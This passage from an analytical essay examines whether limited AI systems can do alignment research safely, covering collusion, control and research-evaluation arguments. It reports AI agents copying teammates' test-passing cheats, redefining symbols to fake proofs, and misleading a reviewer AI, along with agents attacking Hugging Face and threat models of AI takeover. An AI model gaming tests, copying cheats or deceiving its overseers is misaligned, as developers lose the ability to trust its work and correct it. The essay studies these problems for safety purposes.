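None of this required collusion in Karnofsky's sense, since no agent gave up a reward to protect another or stood to gain later from a teammate's cheating. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed its own method made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating when they saw the message and 54 of 84 when they didn't. The experiments are little evidence of how often AIs would make secret bargains, but they expose a weakness in Karnofsky's replies to the worry about collusion. A short horizon might stop an AI from accepting a distant reward, but a cheat that passes a test is rewarded immediately. Differences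 between AIs make a bargain harder to arrange, but an AI can copy another's work without predicting what the other will do.

Using a variety of AIs can still help if some of them don't copy the others' cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But a developer couldn't safely rely on one company's models for this. Vaid notes that in another group's experiments, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

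Cheating has spread in less artificial settings too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing the text that the checking program examined. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

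The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also picked up ideas from one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. But it notes that an agent would probably have found their message board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controlled what the agents saw.

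The results also give some reason for optimism about checks and balances. The reviewer that caught nearly every cheat was the same model as the cheating agents, so a model that copies a cheat to pass a test may still recognize one when reviewing others' work. Warnings from honest agents also helped, particularly if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

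Limiting what agents remember may also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 39% of fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes and 32% of agents that started with an empty record. Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test, so research teams may behave differently. But a developer could reasonably start each critic afresh and have it report before it sees what the others have written.

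## Can a limited AI be useful enough for safety research?

Filtering training data can keep an AI ignorant of a subject, and myopic training can prevent some kinds of cheating. But these methods do little for Karnofsky's plan unless the limited AI can still do important research. The plan also requires people to recognize good research when the AI produces it, and developers to wait for that research before they build more dangerous AI.

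### Research without the power to take over

Some of the research Karnofsky wants from limited AI concerns AIs that deceive people. A researcher designing a test that a scheming AI won't recognize has to imagine how the AI would spot it. Knowing how people can be manipulated helps a researcher catch an AI manipulating its overseer. Karnofsky's narrow system, which knows too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone, would probably be bad at both tasks. A system without situational awareness has a similar problem, because alignment papers describe how developers train and test AIs, and an AI that reads enough of them may work out that they describe its own situation.

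This objection is much weaker for other kinds of safety research. Reverse-engineering part of a network or finding a bug in an experiment takes little knowledge of people. Humans could keep the work that requires more of that knowledge, though only at human speed.

*AGI Ruin* (2022) makes a broader argument. Yudkowsky considers what an AI would have to do to stop anyone else from destroying the world with a more dangerous AI soon afterwards. The action must be beyond what people can already do, yet modest enough for an unaligned AI to perform safely. He says nobody has named such an action because none exists.

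But Karnofsky's plan doesn't depend on a single decisive action. In a March 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that many modest improvements by many people and AIs could add up to a large one. Yudkowsky's argument still matters for timing, because the improvements would come too late if they took five years and a careless developer needed only two.

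In October 2025 Joe Rogero argued that any AI smart enough to solve alignment would probably be smart enough to question why it should solve it. The work would involve thinking for years of subjective time about what motivates AIs, so the AI would be unlikely to overlook its own motives. Rogero called having enough intelligence to solve alignment but too little to rebel "an unstable equilibrium at best". Even if the right level of ability existed, he expected the leading laboratories to advance beyond it without stopping.

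Rogero was criticizing a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, about AIs that outdo top human experts at safety research. Greenblatt conceded that AIs put in charge of all safety work would be able to take over, almost by definition, so people would have to be able to trust their aims. But he thought weaker AIs could do a lot of useful work under close control before that handover, including work on how to align the AIs that would eventually do the rest. Those later AIs would only have to be slightly better than the best human researchers, and he expected them to be much easier to align than vastly superhuman ones.

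Rogero doubted that partial progress would make much difference, because nobody knows how to give even a weak AI particular goals. Greenblatt wanted AIs that don't scheme and that reliably try to do what people intend, even on work that is hard to check, which is less than a perfect match with human values. So they disagree largely about how much alignment a handover requires. If Greenblatt is right, an AI that is safe only because it is weak can do the early part of the research but not all of it.

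Carlsmith calls the useful stage before that point the "sweet spot". AIs in the sweet spot are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do the work, but they have no way to disempower humanity, given the restrictions people have placed on them. Whether an AI has a way to take over depends on its options in the world, whereas Karnofsky's limits are in the AI itself. A general AI with terrible aims can be in the sweet spot if security is good enough to defeat any takeover attempt. A powerful AI that is merely unambitious is outside it, because it could take over and people are relying on it not to want to. Carlsmith calls that situation the "spicy zone".

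The difference matters in practice because developers can enlarge the sweet spot without making the AI weaker. For example, they can monitor it better or have other AIs patch the software it might attack.

Carlsmith describes three ways humanity might fail to benefit from a sweet spot. AIs may already be able to disempower humanity by the time they can help much with safety. They may be able to help earlier, but then progress too quickly for anyone to use the time in between. Or people may have plenty of time and still fail to get useful work out of the AIs.

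He is fairly optimistic about the order in which the abilities will arrive. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he expects that any AI able to escape human control would also be able to do alignment research as well as top human experts. One reason is that a rogue AI would eventually need to solve the alignment problem itself to ensure that its successors shared its aims. If he is right, the ability to take over won't arrive before the ability to do expert-level alignment research, but the two could arrive together.

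An AI system can do important research without being general. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins, yet Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

Alignment research is probably less suited to narrow systems. AlphaFold learned from a large database of protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, and they could check its predictions with experiments. Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith notes that it has few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. That leaves little to train a narrow system on. A general model can make up for some of the shortage with what it has learned from other sciences. The shortage also makes it hard to meet Karnofsky's condition that people first build a mature research process.

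### Telling good research from bad

An AI too weak to take over could still cause a disaster by producing research that is convincing but wrong. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. Their argument applies to limited AI because limiting a system's aims might prevent sabotage but won't make its conclusions correct.

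They consider a program in which each generation of AIs helps estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming. Some of the work, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear standards of success. But someone also has to judge what a model's honesty in tests implies about how it will behave when it has real power. Nobody can check that judgment directly, and people may be systematically bad at it. If people reward AIs for research that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they don't notice.

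AIs may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name from which the model being tested could infer that it is in a test. Scientists usually correct their mistakes when later experiments go wrong, but a mistake in alignment research might not show up until an AI is released and seizes power.

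Even correct findings can mislead people who add them up as if they were independent. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that people think a new model is 50% likely to be scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025. If they all depend on the same questionable assumption, and together provide no more evidence than one paper, it falls only to 1 in 3. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share such assumptions, so a large team of limited AIs could produce many papers that together provide very little evidence.

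Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. He compares much of alignment research to ordinary science, where people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. He worries more about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. He suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of judging the rest.

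Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried automating research that is unusually easy to check. They chose ten alignment failures that researchers can measure with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions planted in a document. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small open model and checked the model's score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

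On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores on the three to five benchmarks for each failure by taking their geometric mean. Because this multiplies the scores together, an agent that made no progress on one benchmark got zero overall, however well it did on the others. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

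The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't see how their ideas scored and then improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Giving agents a human idea to start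 from didn't improve their results.

A smaller experiment came closer to Karnofsky's hope that safer systems would help align more capable ones. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that audit, so the result is weak evidence about failures the audit doesn't cover.

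The agents in the main experiments cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. They mostly resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a success. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

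Claude Opus 4.8 is a general model, not a limited AI of the kind Karnofsky described, but nobody thinks it could take over the world. These results therefore support Greenblatt's view that AIs too weak to take over can still contribute a lot of labor. They do less to answer Bowkis and colleagues, because a benchmark showing that a model lies less often in certain situations doesn't show that those situations would expose a model waiting for a chance to seize power. Nobody has a benchmark for a failure that hasn't been discovered. Chen and colleagues chose their tasks partly because benchmarks could measure whether a method worked without open-ended human judgment, but people still need that kind of judgment to decide whether to trust the next, less limited AI.

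### Waiting for the results

When Karnofsky's post appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that the leading laboratories were pushing hard for generality, which had clearly made their systems more capable. The commenter added that imagining a different approach doesn't show how to get laboratories to adopt it. Karnofsky replied that people had worried about many past dangers without seeing a clear way out, and had still avoided catastrophe. That is a reasonable answer to someone who is almost certain of disaster, but it gives developers no reason to prefer limited AI.

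How tempted developers are to abandon limited AI depends on how much they lose by using it. In November 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AIs with short-term goals might be nearly as useful as AIs with long-term ones. Chance matters more the further ahead people predict, so even a sophisticated weather forecast eventually does no better than a simple average. An AI might therefore be far better than people at engineering but only slightly better at planning a company's next decade. If so, a company could leave long-term strategy to people without losing much.

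Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a deliberate focus on short-term, well-defined goals could significantly delay the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. But he described how developers might accidentally lose this limit. Suppose they reward an AI for code that seems to work well in the first hour after release. The AI learns to fake good results, and a month later the developers find out and retrain it with the faked results as examples of what not to do. The AI may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to avoid only the cheating that someone would notice within a month. In the second case, the developers have given it a reason to care about the longer term.

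Process-based training avoids rewarding an AI for results. Christiano worries about this because he thinks running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to evaluate it, and becomes more important as the engineer gets better than the reviewer. The developers with the most capable AIs would then have the most to gain from rewarding results.

Rules that apply to everyone could make it easier to keep limits in place. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes preventing developers from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but can do only one kind of task, and AlphaFold excels at its one task but doesn't act on its own. Aguirre thinks people can keep control of systems like these. He would use limits on computing power and strict legal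 liability to discourage systems with all three properties.

Regulators could apply Aguirre's proposal without knowing a system's aims, and careful developers wouldn't have to fear that their rivals would go ahead without them. But the proposal might restrict the kind of AI that has been most useful for safety research so far. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments worked for up to two days with little human direction, and would have been much slower if they had needed human approval for every step. If regulators made an exception for safety research, a developer could use the same agents to make AI more capable.

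Carlsmith suggests that if people are willing to slow AI development only for a limited time, they might do best to save the slowdown until AIs can greatly help with safety research but can't yet take over. They could then use the extra time to have AIs do a great deal of that research. He also understands why people distrust a plan to move fast and slow down only just before AI becomes too dangerous, since developers would have a lot of momentum and little practice at stopping.
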